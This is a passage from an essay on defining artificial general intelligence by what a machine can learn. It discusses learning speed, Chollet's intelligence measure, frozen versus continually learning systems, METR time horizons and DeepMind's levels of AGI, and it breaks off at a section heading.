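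Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, because they are mostly talking about different conditions. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun describes what people learn with the brains and lifetimes they have. The invention of chess and aircraft is good evidence that people can master a huge variety of tasks that evolution did not prepare them for, but it is little evidence about tasks that nobody has managed to learn. Goertzel, who takes a middle position, thinks that human intelligence combines some generality with much specialisation, and that any real system will be unacceptably slow at learning some things.

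The learnability definition doesn't depend on who is right, because its comparison with a human works even if humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Similarly, you can check whether a car is as fast as a horse without deciding whether horses are fast. *The Relativity of AGI* calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that can't serve as the basis of a theoretical definition. That criticism is fair if the goal is to prove theorems about general intelligence, but it matters much less if the goal is to find out whether a machine could learn people's jobs.

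The dispute does matter for the name. LeCun said in a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that "AGI is kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is specialised, and that his group at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun still expects machines to surpass humans eventually "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Much of his disagreement with those people is therefore about words. But he has a point about the word "general", because someone who hears that a machine has general intelligence may reasonably expect it to learn anything. A machine could meet the learnability definition and still be unable to learn to see through a scrambled optic nerve, or to do anything else that no human has learned.

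## What does the definition hide by leaving out learning speed?

The learnability definition requires a machine to reach the human level on every accessible task after some finite amount of practice, however large. After *n* examples of a task, one hypothetical learner scores 1 − *n*^(−1/3) and another scores 1 − *n*^(−1/9), where 1 is a perfect score. Both score zero after one example and approach 1 with practice, so both eventually pass any human standard short of perfection. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer the faster learner.

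The table shows how much practice each learner needs, and how long it takes at one example a second without a break.

| Score | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 examples (8 seconds) | 512 examples (about 9 minutes) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 examples (about 17 minutes) | 1 billion examples (about 32 years) |
| 0.99 | 1 million examples (about 12 days) | 1 billion billion examples (about 32 billion years) |

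To reach any given score, the second learner needs the cube of the number of examples the first needs, so the gap widens as the standard rises. After 1,000 examples, the first scores 0.9 and the second scores 0.54, a score the first reached after ten. If a competent human scores 0.9, then at one example per second the first learner matches the human within 17 minutes and the second takes about 32 years. The second would still meet the definition if the standard were 0.99, although reaching it would take more than twice the present age of the universe.

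The exponents are made up, but the curves have a realistic shape. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions a power law, the same kind of curve, between a language model's error and the amount of data in its first stage of training. Theorists have also described far slower learners, such as Levin's search, which works through all possible programs.

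### Examples, hours, computing and money

Besides counting examples, we can measure learning speed by elapsed time, the number of operations the hardware performs, or the money spent on hardware, electricity, data and teachers. These measures can rank the same learners differently. Using ten times as many chips may cut the elapsed time to a tenth without changing the number of examples. A learner that goes over each example a hundred times in memory may need fewer examples but more computing. If chips get cheaper, the cost of learning falls even though the learner hasn't changed.

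The right measure of learning speed depends on what is scarce. Simulated chess games are easy to produce, so the makers of a chess program care mostly about time and computing. A machine that learns surgery by operating on patients has to learn from few examples, because nobody would accept one that operated badly on a million people, even if it learned quickly and used little computing.

A system may also learn quickly in one way and slowly in another. The post *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* suggests that there are many kinds of sample efficiency. Its human examples include learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule behind a visual puzzle from a couple of examples, and getting used to a new job. It raises the question of whether these are basically the same skill. It also reports a common claim that language models need many examples of a concept during training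 but can learn quickly from material in their current input. If that is right, a single figure for a model's learning speed would be misleading, because the speed depends on whether the model is learning by changing its parameters or by using its current input.

### What chess and Atari programs needed

The best-known figures on machine learning speed come from games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a chess program already better than any human. The full training run lasted nine hours and included 44 million games.

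AlphaZero learned chess in less time than any person ever has, but it needed far more games and a great deal of computing power. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero trained on roughly 240 times as many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network on them. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the same games.

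Counting games and counting hours give different rankings even for AlphaZero's own training runs. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of the board game Go, fewer than half as many as for chess, but the Go training took 34 hours, nearly four times as long. Go games last longer, and the program spent 200 milliseconds on each move in training, compared with 40 in chess. The number of examples also depends on whether one counts games or positions. Silver and colleagues trained the chess network in 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions each, or almost 2.9 billion positions in total, including any repeats.

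AlphaZero finished far above human level, so some of its 44 million games went into skill that no human has. A fairer comparison with people would count only the games it needed to play as well as a trained human, because the learnability definition requires only that level.

Atari video games allow a closer comparison. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that a simple neural network learned to play them in 2013 from only the screen's pixels, which surprised researchers who thought such networks too slow and inaccurate for games. DQN, the best-known version of that program, practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester whose scores served as the human benchmark had about two hours. In 2021 another program, EfficientZero, also had about two hours of play on each game, roughly 500 times less than DQN, and its median score across a standard set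 of 26 games was above the human benchmark.

EfficientZero's result shows that a large gap in sample efficiency can close within a few years, at least in simple games. But the program partly substituted computation for examples by learning a model of each game and using it to plan ahead. The human tester also started with more knowledge. Even in a game they have never seen, people expect ladders to be for climbing and enemies to be dangerous, while the program has to learn this.

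Opinions about how fast recent systems learn are easier to find than measurements. In his interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He noted that teenagers can drive after about ten hours of practice. He accepted that evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, but argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, so people probably have a better way of learning in general. Since then, systems have improved rapidly on at least one kind of unfamiliar task. According to ARC Prize, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system works out new games compared with people, rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

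### Chollet's repair

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is the most developed attempt to put learning speed into a definition. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. He wanted a measure that developers couldn't raise just by adding built-in knowledge or training data. Enough of either can make a system excellent at almost any known task, even if it would be helpless at a new one.

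The scope is the set of tasks we judge the system on and the value we place on each. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence is meaningless without a scope, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they could not survive on Venus. Their abilities are general only within a certain range, and he thinks the same is true of minds.

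Priors are the relevant information that a system has before it starts to practise. A bookkeeping program that already contains the tax code needs less practice than one without it, and Chollet counts that advantage against the program. He barely penalises irrelevant information, such as the names of birds.

Experience is the relevant information a system receives during practice that is still new to it. Slow learning lowers the score because a lesson the system has not understood is still new to it, so each repetition adds to its total experience. Repetitions add nothing for a fast learner that understood the lesson the first time.

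Generalisation difficulty is how much more a learner needs for the test than would have been enough during practice. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. A learner may therefore need to keep more than the simplest rule that fits its past examples to handle new ones.

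Chollet combines these quantities into a score. Leaving out some of his notation, it is:

intelligence over a scope = the average over tasks of [value × skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here *GD* is generalisation difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience, each expressed as a proportion of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. The full formula also weights each course of practice by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only sometimes gets a lower score.

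Suppose the shortest adequate bookkeeping program is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 100 relevant bits, so *P* is 0.1 for both, and they reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The first receives 400 bits of new, relevant information before reaching that skill, so its *E* is 0.4. The second repeatedly fails to learn from the information and receives 4,900 bits, counting repetitions, so its *E* is 4.9. Dividing the difficulty by *P* + *E* gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first learner and 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the second. The two are equal under the learnability definition, but the first is ten times as intelligent on this task by Chollet's score.

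The frozen expert also does badly, because a program that can already keep accounts perfectly has nothing left to generalise. Its *GD* is therefore close to zero, and so is its score. Under the learnability definition, the same program meets the standard for accounting without any practice.

The score alone is not enough to determine when a machine is as good as a human. Chollet proposes comparing them on tasks that both can learn, at a fixed level of skill that both can reach. Testers would measure how much experience each needed to reach the level of a human expert. The learnability definition could likewise require the machine to reach the human level with no more than *k* times the experience that the human needed. If a human needs 1,000 examples to score 0.9, the first invented learner passes with *k* = 1, and the second passes only if *k* is at least a million. Someone would still have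 to choose *k*, but the definition would state that choice explicitly.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent too, but they again object mostly to the word "general". A more practical limitation is that the formula accounts for information but not time. A learner that reads a textbook once and takes a century to digest it gets the same score as one that digests it overnight. Chollet recognises this and lists other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include: computing used to learn the skill, computing used to exercise it, time, energy and risk. He leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful for AI researchers to work on.

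### Why nobody can calculate Chollet's score

Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, which for a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits.

No program can calculate this length for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that checks strings one after another until it finds one whose complexity is more than a million bits, then prints it. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

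Compression software gives an upper limit on a file's complexity. If the compressed file and the program that unpacks it take up 5,000 bits in total, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits. But a shorter program may exist even if the software can't compress the file further. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on subtracting or dividing such lengths, so errors in the estimates could make a system's score too high or too low.

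Another obstacle is that the formula requires the shortest program that does the task well enough, which nobody knows for a job like bookkeeping. Chollet also defines skill as an average over infinitely many tests, and his scope may contain infinitely many tasks.

None of this refutes *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which calls for "a computable approximation" and does not claim to give the one true definition. Chollet advises testers to control the quantities without calculating them. He recommends tasks that the developers haven't seen and that assume only the knowledge people seem to have from birth, such as basic ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and space. People and machines then start with roughly similar priors, and testers can count the examples each needs.

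This works for abstract puzzles but not for most jobs. Bookkeepers rely on language, arithmetic and years of school, none of which is innate. To compare how fast a machine and a person learn bookkeeping, testers must decide whether to count those years as part of the person's experience. They must also decide whether to count the model's original training, which may have included more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If they count only the time since the first day of work, they leave out the learning that gave both the person and the model a large store of knowledge.

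### Does speed matter once the learner is an expert?

An obvious reply is that learning speed is not part of competence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks make this reply in a 2026 commentary in Nature, which argues that human-level AI has already arrived. In response to the objection that children need far fewer examples than language models do, they say that a chess master who took ten years to achieve mastery is "just as good a chess player" as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, a reader, quotes this response in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

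They are right about the two masters. Nobody at a tournament would ask how long an opponent had studied, and patients care more about whether their surgeon is good than about how quickly the surgeon learned. The reply also fits the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, which Daily Nous readers quote as requiring a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". That definition covers only performance, so how the system acquired a skill is irrelevant once it has it.

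Slow learning is also more tolerable in machines because engineers can train one program and copy it as often as they like, whereas every surgeon has to be trained. If a million people use the program, even an enormous amount of practice may be small per user. Slow learning may therefore hardly matter for a stable task that many people need done.

But the reply is much weaker as a defence of the learnability definition. Both chess masters have finished learning, whereas a machine that meets the definition may not have started, and people would want it mainly for what it can do later. Whether it takes one year or ten to learn matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to use it. The invented learners differ in learning speed by a factor of a million at a score of 0.9.

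Slow learning may also be a sign that the skill itself is different. Freschi objects that the gap in data is too large to be only a difference in pace. She suggests that a baby recognises patterns, whereas a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. *AI Learning Efficiency* also argues that a general AI would learn more efficiently, and notes that the writer's four-month-old will learn to speak without making huge numbers of requests to Wikipedia. Another reader on Daily Nous, David Duffy, accepts that children learn from much less data but asks whether this makes the two processes incommensurable. It need not, because two learners could use the same method at different speeds, and we cannot tell from the amount of data alone whether they do.

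Sutskever's comparison of two students, also from his interview with Patel, gives one reason why learning speed matters. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thinks the second will have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever says that today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find. The analogy is not experimental evidence, but it illustrates how learners with similar results on one test could differ on the next task. A tester can detect this difference by giving both learners new tasks, without knowing how long either has practised.

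A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a position between Chollet's and Chen's. The speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right, since we can call the slow master and the fast master equally good at chess and still expect the fast one to learn Go sooner.

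### Jobs that change faster than the learner

The chess masters also benefited from rules that stayed the same while they studied. In many jobs, the rules change. Suppose a bookkeeper handles 20 cases a day for 250 days a year, and a new tax code replaces the old one every January, so everyone has to start again. The invented learners each get 5,000 examples before the rules change. The first reaches 0.9 after 50 working days and stays above it for the rest of the year. The second reaches 0.61 by December and never gets to 0.9, because that would take it 200,000 years of work under the same code.

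Whether the second learner fails the learnability definition depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to keep accounts under this year's code, the learner passes, because it would eventually reach the human level with unlimited practice. But the code would have expired long before then, so the skill would be useless. If the task is to keep accounts under whatever code is in force, the learner fails, because its performance never rises above 0.61 and a human bookkeeper who adapts each spring does better. Being good at a changing job includes learning quickly, so the reply that speed is no part of competence is wrong for such jobs.

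In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations rather than high scores on fixed tests. They do not say that this requires speed, but the bookkeeping case suggests that they could, because a system that adapts only after the new situation has passed is not usefully flexible.

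The example is deliberately extreme, since new tax codes usually keep most of the old rules. If the second learner had already reached 0.9, and only one case in a hundred fell under new rules each year, scoring 0.6 on those cases would barely change its average. Slow learning is a serious handicap only when much of a job changes, or when the few new cases matter most, as they might for a doctor at the start of an epidemic.

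*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* discusses another defense of slow learners, which is that if AI needs 2,500 times as much data or experience as a person, companies can simply provide it. The post rejects this as physically impossible, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculations about scaling up reinforcement learning further. It also says nobody seems to claim that learning efficiency is improving fast enough to close the gap soon. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence that efficiency can improve quickly, although working out a short game is very different from learning a profession.

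Patel guesses that new employees at Sutskever's company become productive within about six months. A learner that needed 2,500 times as much experience would take 1,250 years. But 2,500 copies of it could get that experience in six months if they worked in parallel and pooled what they learned, which Patel points out human minds cannot do. The learner would then become productive as quickly as a person, even though it still needed 2,500 times as much experience.

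That only works if there are 2,500 places to practise. A tax office has plenty of accounts, and AlphaZero could generate its own games because it was given the exact rules of chess. But a company with a single factory can't let thousands of copies each practise running it unless someone builds a good simulation first. Some feedback also takes time, however many copies are learning. If a tax audit takes two years to show whether a new deduction was legal, every copy has to wait two years, and by then the deduction may no longer exist.

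## What does it hide about what a system can do now?

A machine that can learn very quickly may still be useless today, because the learnability definition sets no minimum for present capability. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, that "intelligent" has two meanings. We call children intelligent because they can learn, even if they do nothing at a high level yet, but we call experts intelligent because they can solve hard problems, whether or not they are still learning.

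In people, the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks usually go together, so the difference seldom matters. But in a longer report with the same title, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in 2019, Drexler imagines a brilliant expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. We would still recognise the expert's intelligence, even though they can no longer learn anything lasting.

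Machine learning engineers routinely separate learning skills from using them. They train a program, then release a fixed version of it. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards change the program's behaviour during training, but the trained program uses its skills without receiving rewards.

Drexler was criticising definitions of superintelligence that describe what a machine can already do and leave out learning. One example, from the 1960s by the mathematician I. J. Good, requires a machine to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. The learnability definition has the opposite fault, because a system could meet it before it has learned to do much.

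### Three systems and two definitions

Imagine an economy with 100 occupations, each with the same number of workers. A laboratory builds three systems and gives them the equipment and training material for every occupation, so all 100 are accessible.

- The learner can't do any occupation on its first day, but it masters one a month and forgets none of them.
- The frozen expert does 95 occupations as well as trained humans from the first day, but can never learn the other five.
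- The learning expert starts with the same 95 and can also master a new occupation every month.

The table applies the learnability definition and a performance definition that, like OpenAI's charter, requires only most of the work.

| System | Occupations on the first day | Occupations after a year | Learnability definition | Performance definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0 | 12 | AGI | Not AGI until it has learned 51 |
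| Frozen expert | 95 | 95 | Not AGI | AGI |
| Learning expert | 95 | 100 | AGI | AGI |

On the first day, the two definitions classify both the learner and the frozen expert differently. Under the learnability definition, the learner is AGI even though it can do none of the economy's work, while the frozen expert is not, even though it can do 95% of it. The frozen expert would also fall short of a stricter performance definition that required all 100 occupations, but it would still be much closer to AGI than the learner.

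The learner needs 51 months to master most of the occupations if it learns them one at a time. If the laboratory makes 100 copies of the learner, gives each a different occupation and combines what they learn, this takes one month. The learner's status under the learnability definition is the same in both cases.

The learning expert is the most useful of the three, and someone at Drexler's talk asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would beat a system with only one of them. Drexler thought general learning algorithms were very plausible, but he doubted that training one system on everything with a single objective made sense. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and preferred to treat them as separate tasks. Language models have weakened this objection since 2018, because training a single model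 to predict text has given it considerable skill in both chemistry and Greek, though not in controlling a robot that plays tennis.

### How far frozen systems have come

Most AI systems in use in 2026 resemble the frozen expert more than the learner, although they can do far less than 95% of human work. In-context learning can help them within a task, but they don't retain the skill afterward.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the progress of AI models by their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase in under two and a half years. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent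 models by up to 20%. Lowering GPT-5's figure by the full 20% would still leave an increase of about 49-fold.

Newer models have reached the limits of the test. METR's figures are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published a measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol but said the result was not robust.

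A model with a 16-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so it can't necessarily replace someone for two working days. If its failures were independent, it would complete four such tasks in a row only one time in sixteen. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and they leave out much of what employees learn over months in the same office, because each task has to be doable without prior knowledge of the project. Time horizons are good evidence that present capability has grown quickly in one kind of work, but not that a model could learn a different job.

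The growth came from new models, and the old ones did not get better at their work. We could say that the laboratory is the real learner, since it studies its models' failures and trains better successors. Drexler's report similarly describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that a collection of AI services could have this ability even if no single program did. Some programs would do the work, while others would pool their experience, design improved versions and test them before release.

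A collection of programs could meet the learnability definition as a whole even if each working program in it was frozen and failed the definition on its own. Today human engineers supply part of the learning. If AI systems took over the engineers' work, the machines could learn without people, even though no program in the collection had changed its own parameters. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to specify whether they are applying it to a model, a product or a whole development operation.

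### Forecasts, economic effects and danger

Two forecasters who define AGI differently can agree about everything that will happen and still give very different dates for it. If a laboratory switches on the learner in January 2030 and trains a single copy, AGI arrives that month under the learnability definition but not until spring 2034 under the performance definition. If another company releases the frozen expert in 2028, AGI arrives under the performance definition two years before it does under the learnability definition. An average of forecasts that use different definitions would not be a forecast of either event.

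The economic effects also depend on more than the ability to learn. The frozen expert could take over most of the work in the imaginary economy as soon as companies could install it. The learner's first employers would have to pay for its training and put up with its mistakes, but it might eventually be worth more, particularly if new occupations kept appearing. An investor would want to know what each system can do at the start and how quickly it improves, and the learnability definition specifies neither.

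High scores on tests of present skill do not guarantee large economic effects either. In his interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said he found it confusing that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. One of his explanations is that developers, perhaps unintentionally, design training exercises that resemble the tests. If he is right, a performance definition can also lead people to overestimate what a system can do now, unless the tests closely match real work.

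The learnability definition is a particularly poor guide to danger. A frozen model that could break into well-defended computer networks would be dangerous even if it could never learn to referee a football match. It would not be an AGI under this definition, so a law that applied only to AGI as defined this way would not cover it. The same law would cover the untrained learner, which could not yet harm anyone. Covering the learner might be sensible, because it could later learn to break into networks too, but regulators would need to know how soon it could do so.

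A system that learns during use is also harder to test for safety. If testers find on Monday that it can't design a virus, it may have learned how by Tuesday, so they would have to keep checking. A frozen model's parameters would still be the same. Drexler's report argues that people overlook this advantage of frozen systems when they assume intelligence must include learning. Engineers could build a very capable machine that stays fixed between releases, but these people suppose that it must keep changing and so may become unstable.

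The advantage is real but limited, because a frozen model can still behave differently when somebody gives it new instructions, better tools or a document with information it lacked. Testers can rely on an earlier result only if they also tested the model with the kinds of help it might get later.

### Sutskever's teenager

Sutskever accepts that the system he hopes to build may know very little at first. In the interview with Patel, he said that his "superintelligent 15-year-old" would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Releasing it would begin a period of trial and error rather than deliver a finished product. Patel said the original idea, from OpenAI's charter, was a mind that can already do every job, and suggested that Sutskever meant one that can learn to do every job. Sutskever agreed.

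Sutskever thinks two terms led people to picture AGI as a finished mind. People adopted "AGI" in reaction to narrow AI, so they imagined a machine that could do everything. "Pre-training", the first stage of a language model's training, then added to this impression, because more of it tends to make the model better at nearly everything at once. He thinks these ideas "overshot the target", because even "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning to acquire it.

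He uses "AGI" in the performance sense here. Under the learnability definition, people meet the standard almost automatically, because it is set by what people can learn. He argues that it makes little sense to require a machine to know every job on its first day when we don't require this of any person.

That is a good defence of learning as a goal for researchers. But Sutskever's teenager has two advantages that the learnability definition doesn't require. It learns exceptionally fast, and it starts with roughly the abilities of a bright 15-year-old, who can already read, reason and hold a conversation. Sutskever asks where on "the curve of continual learning" a superintelligence would be when it was released, which is a question about what it could already do.

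Patel also suggested that such a system could become superintelligent without redesigning itself, if its copies learned different jobs and pooled what they learned. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely once many machines could learn jobs quickly, but he found its speed hard to predict because the world is big, parts of it move at different speeds, and some countries might have stricter rules than others. The teenager's arrival would therefore matter even if it did no useful work that day, but its effects would depend on what happened next.

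### Is learning alone intelligence?

Some researchers would reply that the definition is right to ignore present skill, because skill is only a product of intelligence. The AGI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. Xu (2024) takes a similar position in *What is Meant by AGI?*, adopting the axiom that anything intelligent can learn. On this view, a microbe that can learn may be intelligent, but a calculator is not.

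Xu's reason is that a machine can solve a problem either by carrying out a solution that a programmer wrote or by discovering one itself. In the first case, Xu thinks the programmer did the intelligent part. This would explain why people often stop regarding a problem as a test of intelligence once a computer has solved it, since they look at how the program works and find that its developers had already solved the problem.

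For Xu, a system learns, or adapts, only if its internal state changes in certain directions and its performance tends to improve while the environment is fairly stable. A generally intelligent system must also be able to adapt to an open environment, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody has specified the problems beforehand. It must do this with limited memory and computing speed, which is more than the learnability definition alone requires.

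Xu concludes that typical machine learning systems show intelligence while engineers are training them but "no intelligence in the test stage". The frozen expert would therefore have been intelligent during training and stopped being intelligent on release, even though it could do 95 occupations. This is hard to accept, especially given Drexler's expert without long-term memory. We might save the axiom by counting what that expert learns and forgets within a conversation, but then we should probably count in-context learning in language models too, and many of them would remain intelligent after training.

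Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reply to Wang with two kinds of system that his definition might leave out. One, the "Resilient Expert", has so much knowledge and so many backup methods for solving problems that it hardly ever faces the shortages Wang considers essential. Their example is how bees navigate, using landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running record of their own speed and direction. A bee rarely lacks what it needs to find its way, but we are still inclined to call it intelligent.

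Their other kind is the "Fragile Genius", which copes badly with uncertainty but does something very impressive. They imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even manuscript paper without help. They say most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because we would struggle to find food or treat an injury without our societies' accumulated knowledge and technology. They do not think this makes modern people less intelligent, since the same specialisation has let people develop quantum mechanics and aeronautical engineering.

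These systems differ from the three in the table. A Resilient Expert may still be able to learn, and a Fragile Genius is already highly skilled, unlike the untrained learner. But both examples show that we ordinarily give a system some credit for what it can do, whatever we think of its ability to adapt. Crosby and Shevlin keep adaptation as the central idea and ask only that the definition give more weight to the difficulty of tasks and success at them.

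Xu could answer that evolution did the adapting for the bee, as the programmer did for the calculator. That answer keeps the theory consistent, and reserving the word "intelligence" for learning may be reasonable in a theory of how minds work. But people also use the term "AGI" to predict what machines will do, for example to the job market or to a computer network, and for that they need to know what a machine can already do.

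### Grading present performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's scheme of levels is the best-known attempt to add present skill to the definition of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Position: Levels of AGI* as a replacement for a single threshold. The scheme rates a system on performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that level).

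The scheme therefore distinguishes a system that excels at a narrow task from one that is mediocre at many. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is a "virtuoso" narrow AI. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems as "emerging AGI", one level below "competent", because they matched skilled adults at short essays and simple coding but did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics. That rating is now three years old and is a poor guide to current models, but readers can still see what it meant and which improvements would have raised it.

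Morris and colleagues include learning among the tasks in their scheme and call it a key prerequisite for generality. Xu objects that their approach overlooks how a system acquires its abilities, so by their standard the best way to reach AGI might be to write a separate solution for every problem and put them all on one computer. Xu underestimates the learning requirement, since a set of fixed solutions could not learn a new task.

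It is less clear how strict the learning requirement is. The learner from the table would get a very low rating on its first day, because it could do almost nothing except learn. The learning expert would qualify as at least "competent AGI" if its skills covered most cognitive tasks. The frozen expert would also qualify if competence at most tasks is enough, but not if learning is strictly required, and the wording supports both readings.

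Morris and colleagues also blur the distinction when they place earlier definitions on their scale. They quote the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", and suggest that it corresponds best to "competent AGI". But an untrained system could satisfy Shanahan's definition and be far from competent at anything. Similarly, one of their principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment". By potential they mean what a system can already do in a demonstration, whether or not anybody uses it at work, rather than what it could learn to do later.

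Other researchers have criticised the scale itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) builds on the scheme but, according to *Defining AI Agents*, objects that it treats generality as either "narrow" or "general". They prefer five degrees, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the scheme needs to explain in more detail how human percentiles correspond to levels. It also notes that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, Google DeepMind. The company could therefore influence the standard used to judge its own systems.

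Several of the same researchers proposed a more detailed approach in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and scores a system on each separately against a sample of people, so strengths in some faculties can't hide a weakness in another. The learner would do very well on learning and badly on most of the rest, while the frozen expert would do roughly the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that good tests of learning are scarce, so the score that best distinguishes these two systems is, for now, among the hardest to obtain.

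They also recommend measuring how quickly a system responds, because a program that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. This speed is separate from learning speed, since a system that learns a task slowly may do it quickly once trained. They would test the whole system, including any tools that come with it, since users get the tools as well as the model. They admit that the same model can then seem more intelligent merely because somebody has connected it to better software.

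## Can a computer program learn every computable task?

The most ambitious version of the learnability definition drops the comparison with humans and requires a machine that can learn every computable task. A task is computable if some program can do it correctly given unlimited time and memory. Keeping accounts by fixed rules is computable, and so is playing perfect chess, because a program could in principle search every possible game. Some precisely stated tasks are not computable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to learn to do this.

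Computer scientists describe computable tasks as functions, which are rules that assign an output to each input. A function is total computable if some program stops and gives the right output for every input. Many programs run forever on some inputs and give no output for them.

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program given to it as input. Every program is a string of digits, so the machine can read the program, then the program's input, and produce the same output the program would. A laptop would be a universal machine if its memory never ran out.

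Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) is a book about measuring the abilities of animals and machines. In the chapter *Cognitive Development and Potential*, he asks whether a universal machine could acquire any ability if somebody "properly 'educated'" it and we ignored speed. He asks the same question about humans because he regards them as universal machines too, in a way. The answer is yes if a teacher may give the machine a finished program, but no if the machine has to learn from examples.

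### When installing a program counts as learning

Hernández-Orallo had already worked on this idea with the computer scientist David Dowe in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), where they point out that we usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. As they use the term, a potential ability concerns how quickly and with what probability a subject will attain the ability. This is stricter than the learnability definition, which a machine can meet even if it needs a billion years. It also depends on the machine's surroundings, because a good education can speed up development and a bad one can spoil it. Estimating the probability of success therefore requires specifying which environments the machine is likely to encounter.

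They also distinguish permanent potentials from temporary ones. An earlier technical report, Hernandez-Orallo and Dowe's *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012), considers both potential universality and potential intelligence. A universal machine can lose its potential. According to the post *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, a machine is universal if, for any Turing machine, some string of bits makes it imitate that machine exactly from then on. Suppose the bits encode a chess program that accepts only chess moves. The universal machine will then play chess forever and never run another program, so it can no longer learn other tasks. Owners of real computers avoid this by restarting them.

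If installing a program counts as learning, the answer to Hernández-Orallo's question is trivial, because every computable task has a program that does it and a universal machine can run that program. A blank laptop would "learn" accounting when its owner installed accounting software. But whoever wrote the software did the learning, and the laptop could not have acquired the skill if nobody had already worked out how to program a computer to do accounting.

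Some human learning looks a little like installing a program. A child who learns long division from a list of steps is given the whole procedure instead of discovering it. But the child still has to work out what the steps mean and correct mistakes, which a laptop doesn't. It is hard to draw an exact line between instruction and installation, so we can ask instead what a machine could learn from examples alone.

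### A sequence that defeats any predictor

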